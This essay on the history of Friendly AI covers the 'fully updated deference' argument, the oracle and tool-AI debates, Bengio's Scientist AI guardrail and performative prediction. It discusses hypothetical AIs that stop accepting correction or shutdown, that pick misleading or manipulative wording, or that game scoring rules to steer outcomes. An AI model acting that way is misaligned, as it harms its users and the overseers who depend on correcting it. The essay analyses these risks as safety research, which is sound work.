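By 2004, Yudkowsky was already harshly critical of his own book. He wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right on his first try, "not even close", although he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in it. He still approved of having put structure before content. He had dropped a strict libertarianism that would have forbidden affecting a person even slightly without consent, partly because so much of human life consists of such effects. In 2001, *What is Friendly AI?* had estimated that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared with making an AI at all. But by 2004 he thought the hard part was designing a framework that does not automatically wipe out the human species, and that this was harder than choosing something nice for the AI to do.

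Yudkowsky later turned against the hope that uncertainty about goals would keep an AI open to correction. In *Problem of Fully Updated Deference*, an article he wrote for the website Arbital in the mid-2010s, he argued that such an AI defers to people only until it has learned whatever it expects to learn from them. After that it can pursue its best estimate without their help, and it has no reason to let them switch it off. If the programmers made a mistake in specifying how the AI should learn from them, it will end up confident in a wrong estimate, with no reason to accept correction. The car-painting AI that starts with a 1 per cent probability for red is already in this position. The 2001 design has a partial answer, since an AI with causal validity semantics could in principle suspect its own method of learning. But the design would have to produce that suspicion, and Yudkowsky had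 never shown how to build it.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that nobody can make a Friendly superintelligence with anything like current methods, though they did not claim that it is impossible in principle. If any company or country builds a superintelligence with those methods, they wrote, it will kill everyone. They called for an international halt, mainly because developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and the engineers understand the process far better than they understand the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the resulting system to have aims that fit its training but diverge from its makers' intentions in new circumstances, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and people went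 on to invent calorie-free sweeteners.

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics required only that an AI represent its goals explicitly. A large neural network has no list of goals that a programmer could mark as provisional. Developers can train it to accept corrections and to talk sensibly about being mistaken, but it could learn to do both without treating its goals as hypotheses, and its behaviour in ordinary use might look the same either way.

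How much follows from this depends on how well the comparison with evolution holds, as does much of the book's argument. Evolution could not inspect its products, change course or run tests before releasing them, while developers can do all of these to some extent. This is a reason to doubt that disaster is as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But these abilities do not supply the missing structure, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case when they say that no one yet knows how to build it in.

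## Whether a question-answering system or a tool must be Friendly

Nobody yet knows how to build Friendliness into a powerful AI, so it would help if some very useful AI could do without it. The two main proposals are an oracle, which is restricted to answering questions, and a tool AI, which calculates and displays options without pursuing any outcome. The term "tool AI" comes from the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky. Yudkowsky denied that either proposal would make work on Friendly AI unnecessary. Much of the disagreement is about how much information about human values an AI needs to give good advice.

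### Why an oracle would need goals

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI which only answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think". He was replying to a recurring suggestion that such an AI would need no goals and so would not need to be Friendly. If asked how to cure a disease, for example, it must choose which data to examine, which hypotheses to try first and how long to spend on each. It must then select one answer from a vast number of possible strings of text, nearly all of them useless. Yudkowsky used the term optimization for whatever steers the AI to the few good ones, and he did not much mind whether people also called its target a goal.

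Yudkowsky thought people overlook the goal behind answering a question because answering feels effortless. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" has no sense of pursuing anything, but the answer depended on a watch they had bought, the ability to turn their head, learned as an infant, and a wish to answer that they never noticed.

A goal of answering questions gives the AI reasons to find more efficient methods, gather information and improve its own code, and nothing in that goal limits how far it should go. Yudkowsky's extreme case was an AI that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get quick, easy answers. In an email exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, proposed a more realistic test for anyone who thinks he has designed a safe oracle. The designer would have to explain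 what prevents harmful side effects while the oracle works on a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computing.

A designer might add a rule that the oracle must affect the world only through its answers. Yudkowsky pointed out that a spinning hard drive moves objects in the next room by the width of a neutron, and that small disturbances can grow into large ones. The AI can't obey the rule as written. A usable rule would cover only the effects that matter to people, and the AI would have to know which effects those are.

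An oracle that thinks safely and answers truthfully can still lead to harm, because people will act on its answers. A Friendly AI acting on its own would foresee the results of its actions and avoid those that people would regret. Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would take the same care with its answers and warn a questioner who was about to lose something valuable. If it would, its builders have already done most of the work needed to build a Friendly AI. If not, people will be using powers that no human could have invented, with only human foresight to protect them.

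Yudkowsky also considered an oracle that could correctly answer the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" He called such a system FAI-complete, meaning that building it is as hard as solving the entire problem of Friendly AI. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't apply to an oracle that can't answer that question, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins.

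Yudkowsky said that giving an AI the sole goal of answering its programmers' questions as they meant them was itself a large problem in Friendly AI, though he did not say that oracles were impossible. In the comments he added that because Nick Bostrom took the idea seriously, he re-examined it every year or so to consider how much safety it would add. He thought the proper name was "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would still need all of the theory.

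Some steps of this argument are stronger than others. Any program that answers questions, even a route planner, has to steer its own computation, but this is different from steering the world. A chess program discards billions of positions without any model of the computer it runs on. To be dangerous in the way Yudkowsky described, an oracle would need a model of the world that includes its own hardware, and some way to act on that model. An oracle that can answer questions about anything would probably have the model. Whether it could act on it depends on how engineers build it, so the universe full of tiny users doesn't follow from question-answering alone. The point about people acting on answers applies to every adviser whose users can't check what it tells them, whether or not the adviser has such a model or can act on it.

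### Armstrong's case for the oracle

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe AI that acts. He imagined a television debate in which Adolf Hitler and Mahatma Gandhi are asked what they would want from a superintelligence. They give long, irreconcilable lists for one with the power to act, but agree that an oracle should stay where it is and answer accurately. The builders of an oracle therefore don't have to settle disagreements about what a good world looks like.

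A reader objected that both men would also have agreed on "obey my commands", although few people think an obedient superintelligence would be easy to make safe. Armstrong answered that this describes a genie, a system that carries out wishes. He thought a plain genie was about as hard to build as an oracle, but a safe one would have to understand the intention behind each command and extend it to unusual cases. A safe genie would therefore have to be Friendly and a safe oracle would not, though he called this a judgement. He also admitted that the word "accurately" hides some difficulties.

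Another reader imagined a manufacturer who asks an oracle how to make paperclips and gets the design of a machine that will turn everything into paperclips. When he asks for a method he would be willing to use, he gets an innocent-looking version of the same machine. He could ask about the consequences before building anything, but someone in the same discussion pointed out that no oracle can list every consequence, and that it can't pick out the important ones unless it already understands what people value.

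Armstrong's other reason was that he doubted anyone would solve Friendly AI before somebody built something dangerous. He thought people were much better at correcting errors than at preventing them, so a safe oracle that helped them design a Friendly AI was a more plausible route.

The television debate shows that people can agree on an instruction, but they would also agree on "cure cancer", which is not a simple instruction. Armstrong is right that an oracle saves some work, but mostly on what Yudkowsky had called content, which he considered a minor part of the problem. It saves much less on structure, because someone must still build a machine that reliably keeps to its goal, however modest the goal is. So a safe oracle may well be easier to build than a safe ruler of the world, but still too hard for anyone to make.

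### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. In the part that *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reprints, he complained that the institute had neglected a distinction between tools and agents. His standard example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The user can print out the route, or change the settings if he dislikes it. Google Maps has no quantity of its own to maximize by getting him to take that route, so it has no reason to trick him.

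Karnofsky described a tool as a program with two steps. It first calculates which action would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. It then displays the calculation in a form people can use, including the recommended action, the likely intermediate results, and other actions that score well. An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action.

In the emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched the first step as a short program. Its logic fits in one line, where f predicts the outcome of an action a from the data and U scores that outcome by what the user wants:

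A* = the action a with the highest value of U(f(a, D))

A tool shows the user the action A*, whereas an agent carries it out. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software and so leave out the instruction to act. His example was Watson, IBM's quiz program, which played as an agent on the television show *Jeopardy!* but could just as well display its best candidate answers with their scores.

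On this account, describing the program as wanting something is a category error, because neither step tells it to bring anything about. Karnofsky therefore held that a tool AI is "not Unfriendly or Friendly". It may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but there is no reason to expect deliberate deception. He contrasted it with an oracle that has goals and that people must restrain, and with one whose goal is to answer helpfully, which he thought might be as hard to design as a Friendly AI. He thought an AI with general intelligence that worked like Google Maps would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, and that it might even solve the problem of Friendliness itself, in which case the institute's earlier work would no longer matter.

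The post *Tools versus agents* illustrates the attraction of a tool with an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first, whereas a person reading a list of both would choose the second, but only if the list makes clear that the first plan kills everybody. "Ends all human suffering within a week at low cost" is also an accurate description, and a hurried reader might miss what it means.

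Karnofsky anticipated three replies. To people who expected AI to arrive through a program rewriting itself, he answered that a tool could take part in such a process for a set number of rounds and still be a tool at the end. To the worry that gathering data is already a way of acting, he answered that the tool treats its data as fixed and can recommend gathering more. Others told him that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He thought that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy for that was security. (The writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, took up the competition between tools and agents at greater length.)

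The distinction between tool and agent AI predates Karnofsky's critique, although a forum post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023), treats the critique as its first appearance. Karnofsky noted that Denis Bider and Shane Legg had described something similar in the comments on *Dreams of Friendliness*.

In 2011, Karnofsky told Tallinn that a powerful tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. He thought Friendliness research would be no use against someone who wanted that, because such a person would not bother with it. Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by attaching a trivial "master" program that keeps asking it what to do next and then does it. His example was a loop that repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the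 atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably possible.

Tallinn also told Karnofsky about a classification from Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. The book, published in 2014, discussed tools alongside these three. Tallinn suspected that tools did not need a separate class. He argued that Karnofsky's machine was either a narrow AI or actually an oracle. If it was a narrow AI, it was safe only because it was well below human level in some crucial ability, such as programming or predicting people. If it was an oracle, it seemed safe because Karnofsky kept imagining it in a narrow domain. Karnofsky did not fully accept either description. He thought a machine might be intelligent enough to cure every disease but unable to improve its own method of prediction,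 because evolution had developed the human method through millions of years of trial and error that the machine could not repeat.

### Yudkowsky's four points

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His first point was that a tool would not make the institute's work redundant. He would want mostly the same team to build one, because a tool and an agent are much more alike internally than they appear from outside. Both need a model of the world that yields predictions and a way to identify the user within that model. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks an expert in optimizing orange sales could not optimize banana sales. If the tool never modified itself, its builders could skip the problems of self-modification, but those were only part of the work.

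His second and longest point was that tools have hidden traps. Karnofsky's program loops through every possible action, which no real planner could do, since thirty yes-or-no decisions already allow more than a billion plans. Google Maps doesn't check every route either. Yudkowsky said he would start with A*, a standard search method (no relation to the A* above) that explores the most promising partial routes first, and switch to a faster variant if that was too slow. The faster variant guarantees only that its route is within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.2 and the quickest route takes 60 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 72 minutes, and the details of the algorithm determine which one.

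Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show how hard such searches can be. Counting the moves in a proposed solution is easy, but it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. People did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing new software. A machine that plans better than people in every domain would have to do the same kind of original research, so he doubted that Karnofsky could get one by copying the human method of prediction onto faster hardware.

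Yudkowsky called four components of Karnofsky's machine "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work. One works out what the user wants, another models the world, a third finds good plans without trying every possible plan, and the last explains the chosen plan. Explaining a plan is harder than it sounds. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check by hand that the protein will fold as the machine predicts.

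Suppose the designers tell the machine to choose a plan and explanation that the user will understand correctly. Yudkowsky borrowed a counterexample from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the machine tells him that he will certainly die of it soon, because it predicts that he will kill himself when he hears this. The disease is then gone at no cost, and he understood the report correctly. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate reports, the machine may tell him something false to lead him to the outcome. If they reward his happiness, it may talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky said that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was only an English sentence, which designers still had to turn into a design. He did not say that any of these failures was certain.

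Yudkowsky offered to show a neutral judge how any precise specification would go wrong. He named the computer scientist Marcus Hutter as one of the few designers who had recognized the danger in their own specifications. Hutter later denied having said he recognized it, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might have misremembered. The example is therefore not evidence that designers come to agree with Yudkowsky, but this does not affect whether the danger is real.

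Yudkowsky's third point was that the institute had not been negligent in failing to discuss tools. The idea had not seemed the obvious solution to John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky or I. J. Good, all prominent in the history of AI, and the leading textbook did not mention it. He also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. A computer reallocates its memory and a car changes its fuel mix without waiting for the user's approval. This defends the institute's record more than it helps settle whether a tool must be Friendly, but the examples do undermine Karnofsky's impression that practically all software works like Google Maps.

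Finally, Yudkowsky argued that the world needs full-time specialists in Friendly AI, if only to judge proposals like this one. Someone has to work out what people gain when a human must approve a machine's plans. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made little progress on stating that gain precisely. This gap is important because Karnofsky was relying on the value of human approval. The reply shows that approval might fail, but it does not estimate how often.

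### Deciding what to mention

The second of these points includes the most important claim for advisory systems, that a machine cannot find good plans or describe them usefully without knowing what people value. Karnofsky concedes part of this in his own design, which includes a function for working out what the speaker wants. He said this function needed only to be as good as a human being, and that only the prediction function had to do anything beyond the abilities of existing people and computers.

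A human level of understanding may not be enough when the search is superhuman. Suppose, using invented figures, that the function that scores plans mistakenly gives top marks to an awful plan once in every 100,000 plans. A person who thinks of ten plans will almost never come across such a mistake, but a machine that scores a billion will come across about 10,000. The machine reports whichever plan scores highest, so the user must catch any mistake by reading the machine's description of that plan.

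Karnofsky thought the description could be simple. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, he proposed an experiment with AIXI, Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. A program would calculate the best policy by Hutter's equation, then use fixed procedures with no goals of their own to print the policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until its policies looked safe, then carry them out by other means. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a poor basis for this because it can only pursue patterns in its own sensory input, not anything in the outside world.

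Yudkowsky's more general reply was that people who ask about a plan's effects want to hear only about those that matter to them. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A machine that doesn't take the value of music into account may describe the plans identically. It might also offer to free up a great deal of computer storage without mentioning that it would do so by overwriting everybody's music. Reporting every effect wouldn't solve the problem, because every action has an enormous number of consequences and the user would be "there forever".

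This gives a test for any summary. A summary passes if the user places about equal value on any two outcomes that the machine describes the same way. Nobody can apply the test without knowing something about what the user values.

A treatment recommendation shows what happens when a summary fails it. Suppose a professional violinist has cancer and her hospital's software compares two drugs. With drug A, 90 per cent of patients survive, and with drug B, 87 per cent. Drug A permanently damages the hearing of 30 per cent of survivors, compared with 3 per cent for drug B. The software displays the survival rates and the five most common side effects of each drug. Hearing loss comes seventh on the list for drug A, so it does not appear. (All these figures are invented.)

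Give survival with good hearing a value of 1 and death a value of 0. Let h be the share of that value that a patient would lose with her hearing. The two drugs are then worth:

Drug A: 0.90 × (1 − 0.30h)

Drug B: 0.87 × (1 − 0.03h)

Drug A is better for anyone whose h is below about 0.12, such as a patient with an h of 0.05 who would be sorry to lose some hearing but could live with it. The violinist's h is 0.3, so drug A is worth about 0.82 to her and drug B about 0.86. The software shows both patients the same page, on which drug A looks clearly better. Every number is correct, and the software has no motive to mislead anyone. It fails the violinist because it describes two outcomes the same way, although she values one at 1 and the other at 0.7.

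Karnofsky replied that ordinary software already copes with this sort of difficulty. Google Maps works from limited data and doesn't reason as he does, yet it makes good predictions and displays them so that he can see what they involve. The same is true of decision-support software like the hospital's. Doctors gave it a short list of approved drugs, so it doesn't search an open-ended space of plans, and a committee chose which columns to display, so it doesn't decide what matters to patients. It therefore needs no knowledge of human values. The violinist's problem can be solved by adding a column or by having a doctor ask what she does for a living.

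The rejoinder is right about software of this kind, but the hospital committee still had to know what patients care about, and when it overlooked hearing, the software could not make up for the omission. A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply made this point about Google Maps, whose programmers worked out in advance that a line on a map is a good way to explain a route. A machine that plans in every domain would have to work out for itself what to show people in each one. The commenter thought this was as much harder than drawing a route as general intelligence is harder than route-finding.

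The violinist could also ask the machine about her hearing. Karnofsky's design allows such questions, and they are a safeguard that doesn't require a theory of her values. But she would have to suspect the problem before asking about it, and the summary gave her no reason to.

Karnofsky preferred to let developers find such omissions by experiment. He observed that they build software people can examine, try it, and correct it, and he saw no reason why this should stop working for AI. He asked for examples of existing software for which this approach had failed and developers had needed to prove safety first. A reader suggested cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation system, where waiting to learn from the first serious failure would be unacceptable. A missing column in a hospital program is easy to correct, although the correction would come too late to help the violinist.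 Whether a superhuman planner would be more like the hospital program or the shuttle depends on how much harm one bad plan could do before anyone noticed.

A general adviser needs to know what people value, but this doesn't show that it must have goals. A machine without goals could still store the violinist's priorities. The argument for goals depends on how the machine chooses its words. Yudkowsky doubted that a program could explain an alien, superhuman plan to people without reasoning about which statements would lead them to understand it. A program that reasons this way selects statements by their predicted effect on the listener, so it needs some standard for a good effect. If the standard is what the violinist would want to know, the program will tell her about her hearing, but if it is how many patients choose the drug with the best survival rate, the program will score better by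 leaving her hearing out. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to deceive is sound as long as the display follows a fixed procedure, but it loses its support once the machine chooses what to display by predicting how people will react.

### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky came much closer to the institute's concerns in the following years. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016), written while he was at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, he recalled guessing that experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about advanced AI but did not bother to explain them. He had thought the distinction between tools and agents was a strong candidate for such a reason. He changed his view after getting to know researchers in AI and machine learning, seeing how *Superintelligence* was received, and hearing reports of a safety conference in Puerto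 Rico. He concluded that no academic field could count as the home of the relevant expertise.

The passage is often useful as a sign that the tool argument had lost its best-known defender, but Karnofsky withdrew less in it than that suggests. He gave up the belief that experts had a good answer they were keeping to themselves. He did not say there that a tool must be Friendly after all, or that a step in his 2012 reasoning had failed. By July 2025 he had joined the AI company Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) reports his belief that humanity is handling the arrival of artificial general intelligence about as badly as possible. That belief is consistent with thinking that a tool would be safer than an agent.

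### Route planners, chatbots and a superhuman adviser

Karnofsky is right about route planners. A route planner must steer its own search, as Yudkowsky said of oracles, but it searches only roads. Its designers have chosen what to score and what to show, and the driver can see the result and take another road. The hospital program is similar, except that its users can't judge a recommendation as easily as a driver can judge a route. It needs careful designers and doctors who know its limits, and asking whether its goals are Friendly would not have helped the violinist.

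A present-day chatbot is different because nobody has chosen the columns for it. If the violinist describes her case to one, it must decide whether to mention hearing, which requires some understanding of what matters to a musician. Chatbots often have that understanding. In 2012 Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to get an AI to understand human language, and two of his four "magical" components, understanding the user and explaining the plan, depend on that understanding. A comment on *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* attributes ChatGPT's skill at interpreting instructions to its first stage of training, in which it learned to imitate human writing. Developers then trained it on examples of dialogue. This suggests that a machine can learn a great deal about human values before anyone solves the problem of Friendly AI.

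A chatbot doesn't fit Karnofsky's description of a tool very well. His tool calculates the best action in one step and prints the result with a separate, fixed procedure, whereas in a chatbot the same network produces both the recommendation and the wording. Developers also commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, which adjusts the wording according to how people react to it. The fixed display was supposed to rule this out. This doesn't show that a chatbot wants anything, but it does mean that Karnofsky's reason for expecting no manipulation, that nothing in the program pushes the display towards a particular effect on the user, doesn't apply to chatbots.

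Most of Yudkowsky's premises hold for a hypothetical adviser far more capable than its users. It would search plans that no committee had approved, and some of their effects might not have a name yet, so users could not rely on a column in a table or a follow-up question to reveal them. It would have to choose a few facts out of millions and explain them in terms its users could follow. Its designers should still leave out any instruction to act, because requiring approval for a plan gives people at least one chance to refuse it. Karnofsky's label, "tool", might be accurate, since the adviser would not have the goal of getting its users to follow the plan. But people would be relying on its standard for what to tell them, and getting that standard right takes much of the same knowledge of human values that a Friendly AI would need in order to act.

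## Systems built to predict truthfully instead of to want good outcomes

An adviser that picks its words by predicting how people will react needs some standard for a good reaction. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, has proposed a system that would instead report how likely statements are to be true, without letting the effects of a report influence its content. If this works, an adviser has to be honest and have no goals of its own, but it doesn't have to be benevolent.

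Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) state this position most fully in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call the system a Scientist AI, after an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world without trying to change it. They think an AI is dangerous in the way people fear only if it combines intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to output probabilities.

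Under one definition, a system has a goal if it prefers one state of the world to another, other things being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into categories by probability has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer gives double weight to mistakes about one category. A language model trained only to continue human text has no goal in this sense either. Today's chatbots usually do, because developers then train them to give replies that people like.

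### Averaging over theories

The design combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory is a set of statements about causes and effects. Simpler theories start with more weight, because each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. The system then multiplies that weight by the probability the theory assigns to the observed data. The answer to a question is the weighted average of all the theories' answers.

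An invented case shows why the averaging is important for safety. An AI agent that runs a chemical plant proposes a new setting for a valve. Theory A gives a 1 per cent chance of an accident and theory B a 40 per cent chance. B takes two more bits to write down, so it starts with a quarter of A's weight, but it makes the plant's past records twice as likely as A does. It therefore ends up with half of A's weight, which is one third of the total if there are no other theories. The averaged chance of an accident is:

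(2/3 × 0.01) + (1/3 × 0.40) = 0.14

A system that used only the best theory would report 1 per cent. According to Bengio and colleagues, ordinary training often produces such systems, because it does not reward a network for keeping several good explanations once it has found one.

Bengio and colleagues want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, their term for a check on other AI systems. When another AI proposes an action, the guardrail considers the plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would break at least one of them. If that probability is above a set threshold, it blocks the action. With a threshold of 5 per cent, it would block the new valve setting. The researchers planned to adapt existing language models for this job at first, and later to train a Scientist AI from scratch so that it would not pick up human drives by imitating human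 text.

Bengio and colleagues also considered whether the theory that best explains the data might contain instructions to pursue some goal. They answer that such instructions make a theory longer, and ten extra bits cut its starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The instructions would probably also make its predictions worse. This is a reason to expect few hidden agendas, but a penalty for length cannot exclude a goal that takes few bits to describe, and they say that the threat needs more research. Yudkowsky's point that any system that answers hard questions must steer its own thinking still applies to this design, though Bengio and colleagues try to make sure that it steers nothing else.

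### What LawZero has published

LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that takes its scientific direction from Bengio's proposals, is developing the Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of the plan into a mathematical argument about the system's central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns a probability.

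They call the Predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in what happens after it answers. It learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers may not favour one version over another because of the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between two saved versions by checking which made fewer errors after release. They can add later events to the data for the next version, but only as ordinary observations.

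Because people write things that are false, a separate process prepares the data by turning most text into a record that somebody said something. When the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the record contains only the fact that the society claimed it in 2025. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should keep it from repeating whatever people say, including their flattery and their lies. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm.

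Their main theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly generated Predictors were grouped by how well they fit the data, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't supply either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a harmful scheme needs many false reassurances that all fit together, which few random Predictors would produce, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a scheme. Both arguments are plausible, but how reassuring the theorem is depends on the actual values of R and C in a real system.

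The argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, people who misuse a truthful Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale. Judging by the announcement, the large tests had yet to take place.

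### When a forecast makes itself true

The theorem is about Predictors that go wrong in a coordinated way. An accurate forecast can also do harm if people read it and react. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this performative prediction. A prediction is self-fulfilling when the reaction makes the predicted event more likely.

In an invented example, a system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. If it publishes a figure below 50 per cent, most depositors stay calm and a run is 10 per cent likely. If it publishes 50 per cent or more, they hurry to withdraw their money and a run is 98 per cent likely. The system can therefore publish either 10 per cent or 98 per cent and be right.

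Suppose that its developers train it to minimize squared error. This means that they record a run as 1 and no run as 0, subtract the forecast and square the difference. If the forecast is q and the true probability is p, the expected error is:

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first part measures how uncertain the event is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second part is zero for both of these forecasts. A weather forecaster can't change the first part, so it can lower its expected error only by forecasting honestly. But the bank forecaster can change p by choosing what to publish. Publishing 0.10 gives an expected error of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and publishing 0.98 gives 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. Training that lowers the error will push the system towards announcing the run, even if the system doesn't want a run or understand what banks do.

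Minimizing error can also make a forecast false. At another imaginary bank, the chance of a run rises gradually with the published forecast, and equals 10 per cent plus half the published figure. The only accurate forecast is 20 per cent (10 plus half of 20), which has an expected error of 0.16. The system can reduce its expected error to 0.10, the lowest possible, by forecasting a zero chance of a run, but that forecast is false because the actual chance is then 10 per cent.

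### Whether a better score would help

Squared error is one example of a proper scoring rule, a rule under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he really expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give a formula that produces such rules:

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o)

Here o is the forecast, F is what happens (1 or 0 in the bank's case), g is any smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere, and g′ is its slope. A higher score is better. The guarantee of honesty holds only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied how to reward honesty when the forecast does affect the outcome. Some of what is possible can be derived from the formula with a little calculus.

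Let p(o) be the chance of a run after the system publishes o, and p′(o) the rate at which that chance changes as o rises. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the reaction is smooth, the forecast differs from the truth by:

o − p(o) = p′(o) × g′(o) / g″(o)

The last term, g″, measures how sharply the curve bends, so a designer can make the error small by choosing a curve whose slope changes fast compared with the slope itself. With the exponential curve e^(50o), g′/g″ is 1/50. At the bank with the gradual reaction, p′ is 0.5, so the error is 0.01. The system publishes 0.22 and the chance of a run is then 0.21, which is much better than publishing 0.

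This doesn't help at the first bank, where the system already has two accurate forecasts to choose from. When a forecast is accurate, F − o averages zero, so the expected score is simply g(o). The exponential curve rises from left to right, so it gives 0.98 a better score than 0.10. Its mirror image, e^(−50o), falls and favours 0.10. Both rules reward accuracy, but the first also favours the forecast that leads to a bank run. No curve is neutral in general, because a curve that bends upwards everywhere has the same height at two points at most. If three or more forecasts would each come true once published, every rule of this kind favours some of them over others. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition of a goal, the developer has then given the system a preference, perhaps without noticing.

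### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed removing the incentive to influence readers by scoring only the answers that nobody reads. After their counterfactual oracle gives an answer, a random event determines whether people see it. Usually they do, and the system gets no reward or penalty. Occasionally an automatic process hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the system. Nobody can react to a hidden answer, so it cannot change the outcome, and an ordinary proper scoring rule works again.

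The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70 per cent of its usual profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and the company then makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. More training could not have fixed this, because the network was learning to predict profits when nobody sees the forecast.

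How serious this drawback is depends on the case. Say a run on the first bank is 5 per cent likely if no forecast appears. The counterfactual oracle publishes 0.05, depositors stay calm, and the true chance becomes 10 per cent. Now say a third bank is in trouble and has a 55 per cent chance of a run without a forecast, and its depositors react to forecasts as before. The oracle publishes 0.55, which raises the chance of a run to 98 per cent. Counterfactual scoring removes the oracle's motive to cause a run, or whatever takes the place of a motive in a trained network, but its forecast can still cause one because people react to what they read.

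The method also requires that somebody be able to check the hidden answers. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work, the hidden cases are informative only if the hospital tries the treatment in them. And when an answer is hidden, people must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict what would happen after people read the second one's forecast.

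Bengio and colleagues prefer to state the condition in the question. For example, a user could ask how likely a run would be if the system's output were deleted immediately. The answer has the same limitation as the counterfactual oracle's, but nobody has to hide real forecasts to get it. However, if the imagined situation contradicts the data so badly that its probability is zero, the mathematics no longer determines an answer, and the system could give any number. They would therefore reject such questions. They would also have a second copy of the system estimate whether publishing an answer would do harm.

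### Choosing between accurate forecasts

The 2026 design handles the bank case more directly. It treats the publication of a forecast as an event, and the Predictor estimates what would follow from it. The probability of a run is 0.10 if the system publishes 0.10, and 0.98 if it publishes 0.98. Each of these conditional questions has one correct answer. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after publication, so it doesn't push the Predictor to favour either forecast.

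Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which forecast to publish to the Scaffold, their name for the ordinary program code around the Predictor. If several forecasts would come true, the Scaffold picks one by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as taking the safest. In the bank's case, it would publish 0.10.

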